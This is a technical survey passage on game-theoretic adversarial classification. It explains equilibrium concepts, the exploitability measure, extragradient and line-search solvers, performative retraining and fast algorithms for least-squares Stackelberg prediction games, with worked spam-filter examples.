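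With one gradient step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Ordinary training lost about 10 points with a second step and almost 20 with a third, while optimal training improved slightly with more steps. These results fit the theory, although they surprised Balcan and colleagues. More steps bring the learner closer to a full best response to the last attack, and full best responses cause the weights to switch sign.

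Partial responses may also help explain why adversarial training often works for neural networks. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that a network trained this way on data with a particular structure learns the robust features with high probability. The proof applies to training by many small updates from a random start, so it doesn't contradict the result of Balcan and colleagues, which is about players who solve their problems completely in every round.

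For linear models, substitution is the better choice whenever the worst attack has a formula. General-purpose convex solvers can be slow on large problems, so *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) develops faster ones. Its classification solvers use projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then returns to the nearest allowed point. Its regression solvers use a series of ridge regressions, least-squares fits with a penalty on large weights.

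The adversary's reply to a nonlinear classifier usually has no such formula. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, compute the reply numerically, along with how it would change with the classifier's parameters. The learner can then allow for the reply during training, much as the term ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| does in the linear case. But in games with separate cost functions, a learner who does this finds the Stackelberg solution, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

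### Smaller steps

If full responses overshoot, the players can instead move part of the way. In the game where the weights were 2, −2, 6 and −10, if both players repeatedly move a fraction η of the distance from their current choice to their best response, each step multiplies the size of the error by about √((1 − η)² + 2η²). This factor is below 1 when η is below 2/3. With η = 1/3, the players spiral into the equilibrium and the error shrinks by about 18% per step.

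This method, called damping, stops overshooting but not every kind of instability. At the middle equilibrium of the three-equilibrium game, the product of the slopes is +1.2, so the players drift away in one direction instead of jumping from side to side. Smaller steps only make them drift more slowly.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) uses damped responses for data that are Gaussian within each class. The adversary alters only the positive class, by applying a linear transformation and adding Gaussian noise, and the expected squared change may not exceed a fixed limit. The classifier maximizes the share of positive cases it detects while keeping its accuracy on negative cases above a chosen level. The adversary maximizes the share of positive cases that the classifier misses. The two shares add to 1, so the game is constant-sum,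 which is equivalent to zero-sum.

Farokhi rewrites both players' problems as convex programs. In round k, each player moves a fraction ϖ/k of the way to its best response, where ϖ is a constant between 0 and 1. Farokhi tested the method on the records of 70,000 people, using a hypothetical scenario in which someone with heart disease forges medical documents to get life insurance.

| | Healthy people classified correctly | People with heart disease who pass |
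|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 89.9% | 20.0% |
| Adversary, unprepared classifier | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Computed equilibrium | 91.3% | 63.0% |

The improvement over the unprepared classifier is large, but the last row may not be an equilibrium. Farokhi infers convergence from the game being constant-sum. That property doesn't guarantee convergence, because the hinge-loss game is also zero-sum and has no pure equilibrium.

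Converting the classifier's problem to a convex program works only if some allowed classifier can make the original objective positive. That objective is the average score of the altered positive cases divided by their standard deviation, so in a Gaussian model it is positive only when the classifier detects more than half of the positive cases. If no allowed classifier can do this, the program's best solution sets every variable to zero, which isn't a classifier. In the last row of the table, the classifier detects only 37%. If the fitted Gaussian model gives a similar figure, the program can't be used to confirm that the classifier is playing a best response.

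Shrinking steps can also make a run look as if it has converged when it hasn't. With ϖ = 0.5, the starting point still has a weight of about 6% in the players' choices after 100 rounds. With ϖ = 0.1, its weight is 59%, although each step by then covers only a thousandth of the distance to the best response. Here too, the reliable check is to compute how much each player could gain by switching fully to its best response.

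### Retraining on data that react

An email provider that regularly retrains its filter on recent mail is, in effect, taking turns with spammers. Research on performative prediction studies how a deployed model changes the data it later receives. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it. When the data change because an adversary plays a best response to the model, a stable model and that response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

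*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the standard convergence theorem, due to Perdomo and colleagues. It assumes that the loss has a curvature of at least γ in the model's parameters, and that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. It also assumes that changing the parameters moves the data by at most ε times as much. Retraining then converges to a unique stable model if

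ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the error by at most εβ/γ. This is essentially the condition μ > L₁₂L₂ again, for whole distributions of data. (The ε here measures how strongly the data react. It is unrelated to the adversary's limit in the game of Balcan and colleagues.)

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining can diverge if any one of the theorem's three assumptions is missing. A provider can meet the condition by raising γ, which penalizes large weights more heavily, but it has little control over how strongly spammers react.

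Convergence is easier when some messages don't react to the classifier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected by the model, the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by 1 − α. In the diverging game with w = 2x and x = 1 − w, suppose that 60% of the messages always keep a feature of 1. The learner then responds with w = 1.2 + 0.8x, and the product of the slopes is −0.8 instead of −2, so the players converge.

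The provider can also keep its old mail and train on all the attacks so far instead of only the latest one. If the learner does this in the one-feature game of Balcan and colleagues, its weight is −0.5 after the first attack, as before, then 0.5 after the second, 0.167 after the third, and exactly zero, the equilibrium weight, after the fourth. The attacks still push the feature to one side or the other, but their average approaches the equilibrium shift.

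*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that methods that combine data from earlier rounds converge on a wider class of problems than methods that use only the latest data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, without assumptions about how the data react, that a learner approaches stability if it retrains on its whole history and then picks at random among the models it has trained. The guarantee applies to the random choice, so the adversary may still be able to exploit individual models from the sequence.

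## Solving by reducing the gain from deviating

A solver can check whether a run has converged by measuring how much each player could still reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. Both amounts are zero only at an equilibrium, so the solver can also search for one by minimizing their sum.

### Exploitability

For weights w and data D, let

V(w, D) = [θ_L(w, D) − min_w′ θ_L(w′, D)] + [θ_A(w, D) − min_D′ θ_A(w, D′)].

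The first bracket is the most the learner could reduce its loss by changing the weights while the data stay fixed, and the second is the most the adversary could reduce its own loss by changing the data while the weights stay fixed. Their sum V is the exploitability of the pair. Neither bracket can be negative, because a player can always keep its current choice. V is therefore zero exactly when each choice is a best response to the other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

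The Nikaido-Isoda function, introduced in 1955, is the same sum of savings for any alternatives w′ and D′. V is its largest value over all w′ and D′.

In the one-message game where the order of moves led to three different outcomes, the losses are θ_L = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w² for the learner and θ_A = wx + ½(x − 1)² for the adversary. When the learner leads, they reach w ≈ 0.306 and x ≈ 0.694. The adversary is already playing a best response there, so it adds nothing to the exploitability. The learner could lower its loss from 0.357 to 0.337 by changing w, so the exploitability is about 0.020. It is about 0.031 at the pair reached when the adversary leads, and zero at the simultaneous equilibrium.

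Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, warn that V is not the amount by which total costs would fall if both players switched to their best responses at once. In the same game, a filter with w = 0 facing the original message has an exploitability of 0.25, all of which comes from what the learner could save. If the learner moves to w = 0.5 to get that saving, the adversary's cost rises from 0 to 0.5, so the total cost rises by 0.25.

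In a zero-sum game, J(w, α) appears in both brackets with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

V(w, α) = max_α′ J(w, α′) − min_w′ J(w′, α).

The smallest possible exploitability is therefore the min-max value minus the max-min value. In the hinge-loss game without an equilibrium, it is 0.0686 − 0.0514, or about 0.017. If exploitability levels off well above zero from every starting point, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

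### Moving towards both best responses

Brückner and colleagues built two solvers for the game in which the adversary changes each message separately. One of them, the inexact line search, works like this:

1. Start with some weights and the unaltered messages.
2. Compute each player's best response to the other's current choice.
3. Try moving both players all the way to their best responses. If exploitability doesn't fall by enough, try a fifth of the distance, then a twenty-fifth, and so on.
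4. Make the first move that passes, and return to step 2 until the choices stop changing.

"Enough" means at least σt‖d‖², where d is the vector from the current pair to the best responses, t is the fraction of d that the players move, and σ is 0.001. The search is inexact because it takes the first acceptable t instead of looking for the best one. Brückner and colleagues treat the adversary as n players, one per message, as in their proof of uniqueness, and multiply the savings on message i by c_L,i / c_A,i. The weighted sum is zero at the same pairs where V is zero.

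The direction is the same as in the damped best responses of the last section, but the solver finds the step size itself. Consider the game with best responses w = 2x and x = 1 − w, in which players who take turns move ever further from the equilibrium. Its exploitability is

V = ¼(w − 2x)² + ½(x + w − 1)².

At w = 2 and x = 1, V is 2. A full step to w = 2 and x = −1 would raise V to 4, so the solver rejects that step. A fifth of the step leads to w = 2 and x = 0.6, where V is 1.44. In every round, the full step would double V and a fifth of it cuts V by 28%, so the players converge.

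Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2008) developed the underlying theory in *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search*. The solver requires a positive definite Jacobian, which also makes the equilibrium unique. A short enough step towards the best responses then lowers exploitability from any pair of strategies except the equilibrium.

Without that condition, the search can get stuck. In the spam game with three equilibria, where θ_A = wx + 0.05(x − 6)², changing the original feature from 6 to 6.2 leaves only one equilibrium, at w ≈ 0.255 and x ≈ 3.65. But exploitability also has a local minimum of about 0.00005 near w = 0.487 and x = 1.31. A solver that accepts only steps that lower exploitability can stop there, far from the equilibrium.

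Marrinan and colleagues' method also has this limitation, but it does not need a positive definite Jacobian. In their games, each player's cost is an average over random events, which the solver can only estimate by sampling. To make V differentiable, they subtract a penalty of (a/2)‖u − v‖² when comparing the current pair u with an alternative v, where a is a positive constant. The new function is still zero exactly at the equilibria, provided each player's cost is convex in its own choice. They prove that gradient descent on this function reaches a stationary point, where the slope gives no direction of improvement. A stationary point is an equilibrium only under a further condition, which the game with 6.2 does not meet.

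### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

The line search is expensive because every test of a step requires new best responses for both players. The second solver of Brückner and colleagues uses only slopes. Write u for the pair of choices and g(u) for the pseudo-gradient, the vector of slopes in Rosen's condition. If each player's cost is smooth and convex in its own choice, u\* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

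g(u\*)·(u − u\*) ≥ 0 for every allowed u.

This condition, a variational inequality, means that neither player can lower its cost by a small move in any allowed direction. Convexity ensures that a larger move won't help either. If no constraint binds, the condition reduces to g(u\*) = 0.

The obvious way to look for such a point is for each player to take a small step down its own slope, over and over. This can fail even in a very simple game. Let the learner choose w to minimize the product wa, and let the adversary choose a to maximize it. The only equilibrium is at w = a = 0. With a step size of η, simultaneous gradient steps give

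w_new = w − ηa, a_new = a + ηw.

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². The players therefore spiral outwards at any step size, though more slowly when η is smaller. In the limit of infinitely small steps they circle the equilibrium, as Mourrat (2026) notes in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*. If the players alternate steps, so that the adversary reacts to the learner's new weight, they stop drifting outwards but still circle without converging.

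The extragradient method adds a trial step. The players first take a gradient step, compute the slopes at the point they reach, and then go back and use those slopes to step from the original point. In the product game,

w_new = w − η(a + ηw), a_new = a + η(w − ηa),

and the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5 and a start at w = 1 and a = 0, the two methods give:

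| Step | Plain gradient (w, a) | Distance | Extragradient (w, a) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.90 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | (0.31, 0.75) | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | 1.40 | (−0.14, 0.72) | 0.73 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.5) | 1.56 | (−0.46, 0.47) | 0.66 |

At any point in this game, following the slopes moves the players at right angles to the line towards the equilibrium, so a straight step takes them outwards, off the circle. The trial point is a little further round, so applying its slopes from the original point moves the players slightly inwards.

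Classification games also have regularizers, which pull the players inwards. Plain steps then converge if they are short enough, but can be very slow. Suppose the learner's penalty in the product game is 0.005w² and the adversary's is 0.005a². Plain steps converge only if η is below about 0.02, and even with the best η, it takes about 46,000 of them to reduce the distance to the equilibrium to a tenth of its initial value. The extragradient method with η = 0.5 takes 21 steps.

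### The extragradient solver

Brückner and colleagues use a modified version that chooses its own step sizes. In each round it does the following:

1. Take a gradient step from the current pair u, and if the result is outside the allowed sets, replace it with the nearest allowed pair. Call the vector from u to this pair d.
2. Move a fraction t of the way along d to a trial pair ū. Start with t = 1 and divide it by five until −g(ū)·d ≥ σ‖d‖².
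3. Return to u and move against g(ū) by γ g(ū), where γ = −t g(ū)·d / ‖g(ū)‖². If necessary, go to the nearest allowed pair again.

The formula for γ looks arbitrary but has a geometric meaning. Suppose g is monotone, which is the inequality for uniqueness with ≥ in place of >. Then

g(ū)·(ū − u\*) ≥ g(u\*)·(ū − u\*) ≥ 0,

where the second inequality is the variational inequality itself. The equilibrium is therefore on one side of the flat surface through ū at right angles to g(ū). The test in step 2 guarantees that u is on the other side. Step 3 moves u to the nearest point on that surface, which brings it closer to u\* although the solver doesn't know where u\* is.

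In the product game, the solver goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0.5), halving its distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) every two rounds. Brückner and colleagues state that in the classification game, the solver converges to the equilibrium under the same conditions that make the equilibrium unique.

The argument uses monotonicity only to show that g(ū)·(ū − u\*) ≥ 0. A point u\* that satisfies this inequality for every allowed ū is called a Minty solution, and it can exist even if g isn't monotone. *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves that if a game has a Minty solution, some subsequence of the pairs produced by the original extragradient method converges to a solution.

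Users normally keep the last pair a solver produces, but many guarantees cover only the average of all the pairs so far, or require a step size based on how fast the slopes can change. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) removes both limitations for monotone problems. Its methods don't need to know how fast the slopes can change, and the error of the last pair shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. One version chooses its step sizes by backtracking and doesn't need a single limit on the rate of change that holds everywhere. This is useful for classification games, where the slope of the learner's cost changes faster as the messages get longer, so such a limit exists only if their length is bounded.

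### Kernels and running times

Both solvers also work with kernels. Write α for the learner's n weights on the training messages and Ξ for the adversary's n × n matrix. Let K be the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and eᵢ the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The score of the changed message i is αᵀKΞeᵢ, and the penalties are

(ρ_L / 2) αᵀKα and (ρ_A / 2n) trace[(Ξ − I)ᵀK(Ξ − I)].

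The solvers then run as before, with α in place of w and column i of Ξ in place of message i.

In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues instead use kernel principal component analysis, which gives each of the n training messages n coordinates whose dot products equal the kernel values. The linear solvers then run on these coordinates. This greatly reduces the number of variables even with a linear kernel. The emails from their email service provider have 541,713 distinct features, so an adversary who alters 400 training messages would have to choose about 217 million numbers with the original features, compared with 160,000 with the new coordinates.

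The new coordinates also make the penalty an ordinary squared length, which is strongly convex even when K is singular. If two training messages are identical, K is singular and some changes to α affect neither the scores nor the penalty, so the equilibrium α is not unique, although the classifier may be.

Brückner and colleagues timed both solvers on 50 to 3,200 training emails. The line search usually converged in a few iterations, but each iteration requires solving several optimization problems, and the total time was up to 150 times that of ordinary training. An extragradient iteration takes much less computation, but the solver often needed several thousand of them. Neither solver was clearly faster, so the line search makes sense when best responses are quick to compute, and the extragradient method when they aren't.

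### Checking the answer

Brückner and colleagues stop both solvers when the squared length of the last step is at most 10⁻¹⁴, and they count a run as failed only if the solver has shortened a trial step more than 30 times. Eleven reductions by a factor of five shrink a step to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its original length, so a run could be counted as converged while the best responses are still one unit away.

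The safer check is to compute the exploitability of the final pair. This involves retraining the classifier on the final data with an ordinary solver, computing the adversary's best response to the final weights, and recording how much each player gains by deviating. The two gains are best reported separately, because a large one shows which player's problem needs attention.

If these computations are inexact, they may miss part of the savings, so they give only a lower bound on exploitability. The slopes give an upper bound. For the costs of Brückner and colleagues with squared-distance penalties,

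V ≤ ‖slope of θ_L in w‖² / (2ρ_L) + n ‖slope of θ_A in the messages‖² / (2ρ_A).

This holds because each regularizer gives its player's cost a minimum curvature, which limits how far the cost can fall from a point with a given slope. At w ≈ 0.306 and x ≈ 0.694, the bound is 0.029 and the true exploitability is 0.020.

How small the exploitability must be depends on the game. At the false solution in the game with 6.2, exploitability is 0.00005, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept it. When the Jacobian is positive definite everywhere, small slopes imply that the pair is close to the equilibrium. In other cases, it helps to tighten the tolerance and check whether the pair moves.

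The next check is to restart the solver from the unaltered data and from several random pairs, preferably with both methods, and compare the final weights. If the weights differ even though every run has almost zero exploitability, the game probably has several equilibria.

Finally, each best response must be a global optimum. Convex costs guarantee that any local optimum is global, but when the adversary maximizes a convex loss, a local search can miss the best attack, as in the hinge-loss game. The same problem affects the shortcut in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019), which replaces each best response with a single gradient step. The measure then takes much less computation, but it is zero wherever every player's gradient is zero. With non-convex costs, such a point may not be an equilibrium, so the adversary's search should start from several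 points or use a formula for the worst attack if one exists.

### Costs that are not convex

The guarantees above don't apply when costs aren't convex, as with neural networks. The thesis *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) cites a proof that finding even local solutions is intractable in general, so no method can be expected to work for every such game. Recent work therefore looks for conditions weaker than convexity that are still strong enough to be useful.

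One of them is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires that for some μ > 0,

‖slope of f‖² ≥ 2μ (f − lowest value of f).

The upper bound on V relies on this inequality. Strongly convex functions satisfy it, as do many nonconvex functions. It rules out points above the minimum where the gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent finds the minimum.

In a zero-sum game, players can fail to converge even when each player's objective satisfies the condition in its own variable. Mourrat proves this by constructing a smooth function on a square with a single saddle point. When both players follow their slopes continuously, they circle the saddle point forever from some starting points. This can happen even if the function is strongly convex in one of the variables. Players who start close enough to the saddle point do converge, and earlier work proved convergence for versions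 in which one player moves much faster than the other.

*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) considers games with any number of players, each with a separate cost. If each cost satisfies the PL condition in its player's own choice, any point where every player's slope is zero is a Nash equilibrium, though there may be several. The algorithm updates one randomly chosen player at a time. It follows either that player's own slope or a combination of that slope and the slopes at the best responses, depending on which is expected to reduce exploitability. In a two-player test game where ordinary gradient steps failed, the algorithm reached the equilibrium from every starting point tested.

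The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists and that gradients change at a limited rate over the whole space. The regularizers in the classification games guarantee the PL condition, but the limit on this rate holds only if the weights and messages are bounded. In regions where the algorithm simply descends the exploitability, the proof also needs a PL-type condition on exploitability itself. The game with 6.2 fails this condition at its false solution, where the gradient of V is zero but V is not.

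Zhao, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient*, minimize a smooth function that, like V, measures how far a point is from solving the variational inequality. Their method doesn't need a Minty solution, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. However, the guarantee is local, so this method also needs a suitable starting point, and it requires conditions that link the size of the function to the distance from a solution.

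*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves convergence for zero-sum games between two neural networks. The proof relies on hidden convexity, meaning that the objective is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, even though it isn't convex or concave in their weights. The objective then satisfies the PL condition for both players as long as small changes to the weights can move the outputs in every direction. The paper shows that very wide networks have this property at random initialization, and that alternating gradient steps don't move the weights far enough to lose it. With high probability, the players converge to a saddle point, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

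The theorem assumes that a saddle point exists, that each network has one hidden layer with smooth activation functions, and that the initial weights are Gaussian with suitably small variances. The width must grow at least as fast as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features. For 400 messages with 100 features, n³/d is 640,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that networks used in practice are usually much deeper and have layers of fixed width.

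For spam filters, the form of the objective is a bigger obstacle than the width. The objective must be the sum of a term for each network's outputs and a term that multiplies the two sets of outputs together. In adversarial training, the altered messages go through the learner's own network, so the loss can't generally be written in this form. A second theorem covers players who choose the inputs to fixed random networks, but in that setting the learner has no weights to train.

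## Solving when the classifier commits first

If the learner publishes its weights first, it no longer needs a pair of choices that both players want to keep. It needs the weights with the lowest cost after the adversary has responded:

min_w max_{D in S(w)} θ_L(w, D), where S(w) is the set of all D that minimize θ_A(w, D).

This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with a second optimization problem among its constraints. The maximum matters only when the adversary has several best responses. Taking it means assuming that the adversary picks the one that is worst for the learner.

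Brückner and Scheffer point out that bilevel programs are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. Most of the difficulty comes from limits on the adversary's choices. Suppose the adversary has the linear loss with ρ_A = 1, and features can't be negative. The adversary's best value for feature j is then xⱼ − wⱼ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The learner's objective follows a different formula for each combination of features held at zero, with kinks where the formulas meet. A single message with 20 features has about a million combinations.

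The usual approach replaces the adversary's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained minimum. These conditions still contain an either-or choice for each constraint, which must hold with equality or have a multiplier of zero. According to Brückner and Scheffer, methods that relax this choice work only on small problems and may not even reach a local optimum.

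### One number per message

Brückner and Scheffer remove the limits. They let the changed messages lie anywhere in the feature space and assume that the adversary's loss is convex and smooth. The adversary's cost then has a single minimum, where its slope is zero:

c_A,i ℓ_A′(w·ẋᵢ) w + (ρ_A / n)(ẋᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

Solving for the changed message gives

ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ w, with τᵢ = −(n c_A,i / ρ_A) ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²).

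The best attack moves each message along w, because any movement at right angles to w would add to the penalty without changing the score. The adversary therefore chooses only one number, τᵢ, per message. For 400 emails with their original features, this leaves 400 unknowns instead of about 217 million.

The learner now minimizes

Σᵢ c_L,i ℓ_L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_L / 2)‖w‖²

over w and all the τᵢ, with the equation for each τᵢ as a constraint. If the losses are smooth enough, sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of quadratic approximations, can find a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. The problem is generally not convex in w and τ together, so this point may be only a local optimum, and it is worth starting the solver from several places.

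With a kernel, w is a weighted sum of the n training messages, and the problem has 2n unknowns however many features there are. The solver doesn't have to find a real message that matches each changed description, because the learner only needs w.

### Linear, logistic and worst-case losses

The linear loss has a slope of 1, so τᵢ is simply −n c_A,i / ρ_A. With equal cost factors, every score falls by

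κ = ‖w‖² / ρ_A.

If the learner uses the hinge loss, a spam message now avoids loss only if its original score is at least 1 + κ, and a legitimate message only if its score is at most −(1 − κ). With ‖w‖² = 0.5 and ρ_A = 2, for example, the thresholds are 1.25 and −0.75. These are the constraints of a support vector machine with uneven margins, an existing method that requires a larger margin on one side of the boundary than on the other. As ρ_A grows, κ goes to zero and the constraints approach those of an ordinary support vector machine.

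The two models that Brückner and Scheffer call equivalent give the same classifier only after an adjustment to ρ_L. Copying κ into an uneven-margin machine isn't enough, because in the game κ grows with the weights w, and the leader takes this into account. This dependence on w also makes the game non-convex, because larger weights push the scores of legitimate messages further down, which helps the learner. The linear version was still the fastest of the game models in their experiments.

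With the adversary's logistic loss, log(1 + e^z), the slope is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones. If z is the original score, the score s after the attack solves

s + κ / (1 + e^(−s)) = z.

The left side always increases with s, so there is exactly one solution. When κ = 2, a spam message's score falls from 3 to about 1.40, while a legitimate message's score falls only from −3 to about −3.09. Under the linear loss, both scores would fall by 2.

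The reduction doesn't apply to the worst-case loss, the negative of the learner's, because it generally isn't convex. Brückner and Scheffer instead replace the penalty on changes with a fixed limit r on how far each message may move. For the hinge loss, the most damaging move then has a formula, and the learner minimizes

Σᵢ c_L,i max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + r‖w‖) + (ρ_L / 2)‖w‖²,

which is convex. This is a case of an earlier method, the support vector machine for invariances. Brückner and Scheffer describe the limit and the penalty as equivalent formulations, but that is true only if one recomputes the limit for every w and every message. With one fixed limit, it is a different and easier game.

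### The squared-loss game

None of the non-convex problems above comes with a guarantee that the solver has found the best weights. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, gave the first method with such a guarantee, for the case in which both players use the squared loss. The adversary has a target tᵢ for each instance, the score it would like the learner to give, and minimizes

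(w·ẋᵢ − tᵢ)² + γ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The learner minimizes Σᵢ (w·ẋᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the true value. In one test, the values are quality ratings of red wine, and producers want any wine rated below some threshold to get the threshold rating. For a spam filter, y would be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and every sender's target would be −1. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, found the results interesting but the setting fairly narrow.

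The attack again moves along w. Let a = ‖w‖²/γ. Setting the adversary's slope to zero gives the score after the attack,

w·ẋᵢ = (w·xᵢ + a tᵢ) / (1 + a),

which is a weighted average of the original score and the adversary's target. Large weights or a small penalty γ bring the score closer to the target. The learner therefore has to minimize

Σᵢ [ (w·xᵢ + a tᵢ) / (1 + a) − yᵢ ]², with a = ‖w‖²/γ.

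This is a fractional program, since the unknowns appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

In a game with one instance, let x = 1, y = 1, the adversary's target be 0, and γ = 1. The score after the attack is w/(1 + w²), which has a maximum of ½ at w = 1, so the learner's best weight is 1. The adversary then halves the feature, and the learner's loss is ¼. Without a regularizer, this game has no Nash equilibrium, but it does have a solution when the learner commits first.

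### From thirty semidefinite programs to one

Bishop and colleagues search for the lowest possible loss by bisection. They guess a value, test whether it is too high or too low, halve the interval and repeat. Each test requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalue). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found that this takes about 30 semidefinite programs per problem and showed that one is enough.

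Their program looks for the largest number μ for which some ν satisfies

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + a tᵢ − (1 + a) yᵢ)² − μ(1 + a)² + ν(‖w‖²/γ − a) ≥ 0

for every w and every a, even where a is not equal to ‖w‖²/γ. When a does equal ‖w‖²/γ, the last term vanishes, and dividing by (1 + a)² shows that the learner's loss is at least μ. So every such μ is a lower bound on the loss. A theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, the S-lemma, implies that the largest μ is exactly the lowest loss. The inequality says that a quadratic function is never negative, which is equivalent to a matrix being positive semidefinite.

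In the one-instance game, μ = ¼ and ν = 1 give

(w − 1 − a)² − ¼(1 + a)² + w² − a ≥ 0.

The left side is a convex quadratic whose minimum is zero, at w = 1 and a = 1, so no weight achieves a loss below ¼.

The same paper goes on to simplify the program. A change of coordinates, which requires one spectral decomposition (finding all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix), makes the matrix diagonal except for its last row and column. The matrix condition then becomes a list of simple inequalities, which form a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle much faster. One can also read them as a formula for the best μ at a given ν:

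μ = ¼ [ k − ν − Σⱼ eⱼ² / (dⱼ + ν/γ) ],

where k and the dⱼ and eⱼ come from the decomposition. What remains is a concave maximization over the single number ν, subject to dⱼ + ν/γ ≥ 0 for every j. In the example, μ = ¼[4 − ν − 4/(1 + ν)], which is largest at ν = 1. The weights come from a system of linear equations, which had a unique solution in every test.

For 1,000 instances with 2,000 features, the 30-step search took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the second-order cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second-order cone program is over 20,000 times faster than the search, but this excludes the 0.41 seconds spent on the spectral decomposition. With that time included, the method is nearly 10,000 times faster.

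### The unit sphere

The decomposition becomes the bottleneck when there are tens of thousands of features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it by changing variables. Define

u = 2w / (√γ (1 + a)) and h = (a − 1) / (a + 1).

Since ‖w‖² = γa,

‖u‖² + h² = [4a + (a − 1)²] / (1 + a)² = 1,

so the pair r = (u, h) lies on the unit sphere. The score after the attack becomes (√γ/2) xᵢ·u + (1 + h) tᵢ/2, which is linear in u and h, and the fraction is gone. The learner minimizes

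Σᵢ [ (√γ/2) xᵢ·u + (h/2) tᵢ − (yᵢ − tᵢ/2) ]² subject to ‖u‖² + h² = 1.

This is ordinary least squares with the solution constrained to a sphere. The weights are then w = √γ u / (1 − h).

This is the stereographic projection that mapmakers use to flatten a globe. Zero weights correspond to the south pole, h = −1, and the weights grow without limit towards the north pole, h = 1. In the one-instance game, the objective (u/2 − 1)² is smallest at u = 1 and h = 0, so the formula gives w = 1.

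If the north pole is the only minimum, the original game has no best weights. Suppose two instances both have x = 1, their true values are 1 and 2, and each adversary's target is the true value. No weight fits both unaltered instances. But as the weight w grows, each adversary can move its score to the target more easily, so the learner's loss keeps falling towards zero. A computed h very close to 1 suggests that the game may have no best weights.

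A penalty on large weights would prevent the problem, but it doesn't fit the method because ‖w‖² in the new variables is γ(1 + h)/(1 − h), which isn't quadratic. Regularizing the learner therefore requires going back to a general solver.

Wang and colleagues tested two solvers on the sphere. One is a Krylov subspace method, which builds the solution from repeated multiplications by the data matrix. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the data, and it is guaranteed to reach the global minimum to any chosen accuracy, though in some cases only after a small random change to the problem. The other is a Newton-type method that moves along the surface of the sphere and has no such guarantee. On 5,000 instances with 10,000 features and no zero entries, the second-order cone method took 94.5 seconds, the Newton-type method 52.8 and the Krylov method 1.6.

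### Splitting the loss from the sphere

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve the sphere problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. Without its constant term, the objective is r·Hr − 2b·r, where H = LᵀL, b = Lᵀ(y − t/2), and L is the matrix whose row i is (√γ xᵢ/2, tᵢ/2).

ADMM works with two copies of the solution. The copy r reduces the loss and may leave the sphere, while the copy s always stays on it. A third vector v accumulates the difference between them. After choosing a penalty ρ > 0 and a starting point on the sphere, each round does the following:

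1. Set r to the solution of (H + (ρ/2) I) r = b + (ρ/2)(s + v), where I is the identity matrix. This lowers the loss while keeping r close to s + v.
2. Set s to (r − v) / ‖r − v‖, the point on the sphere nearest to r − v.
3. Add s − r to v.
4. Stop if r and s nearly agree and s has almost stopped moving.

On the one-instance game with ρ = 2, a run starting from w = 0 and v = 0 gives weights 0.19, 0.34, 0.45 and so on, approaching 1.

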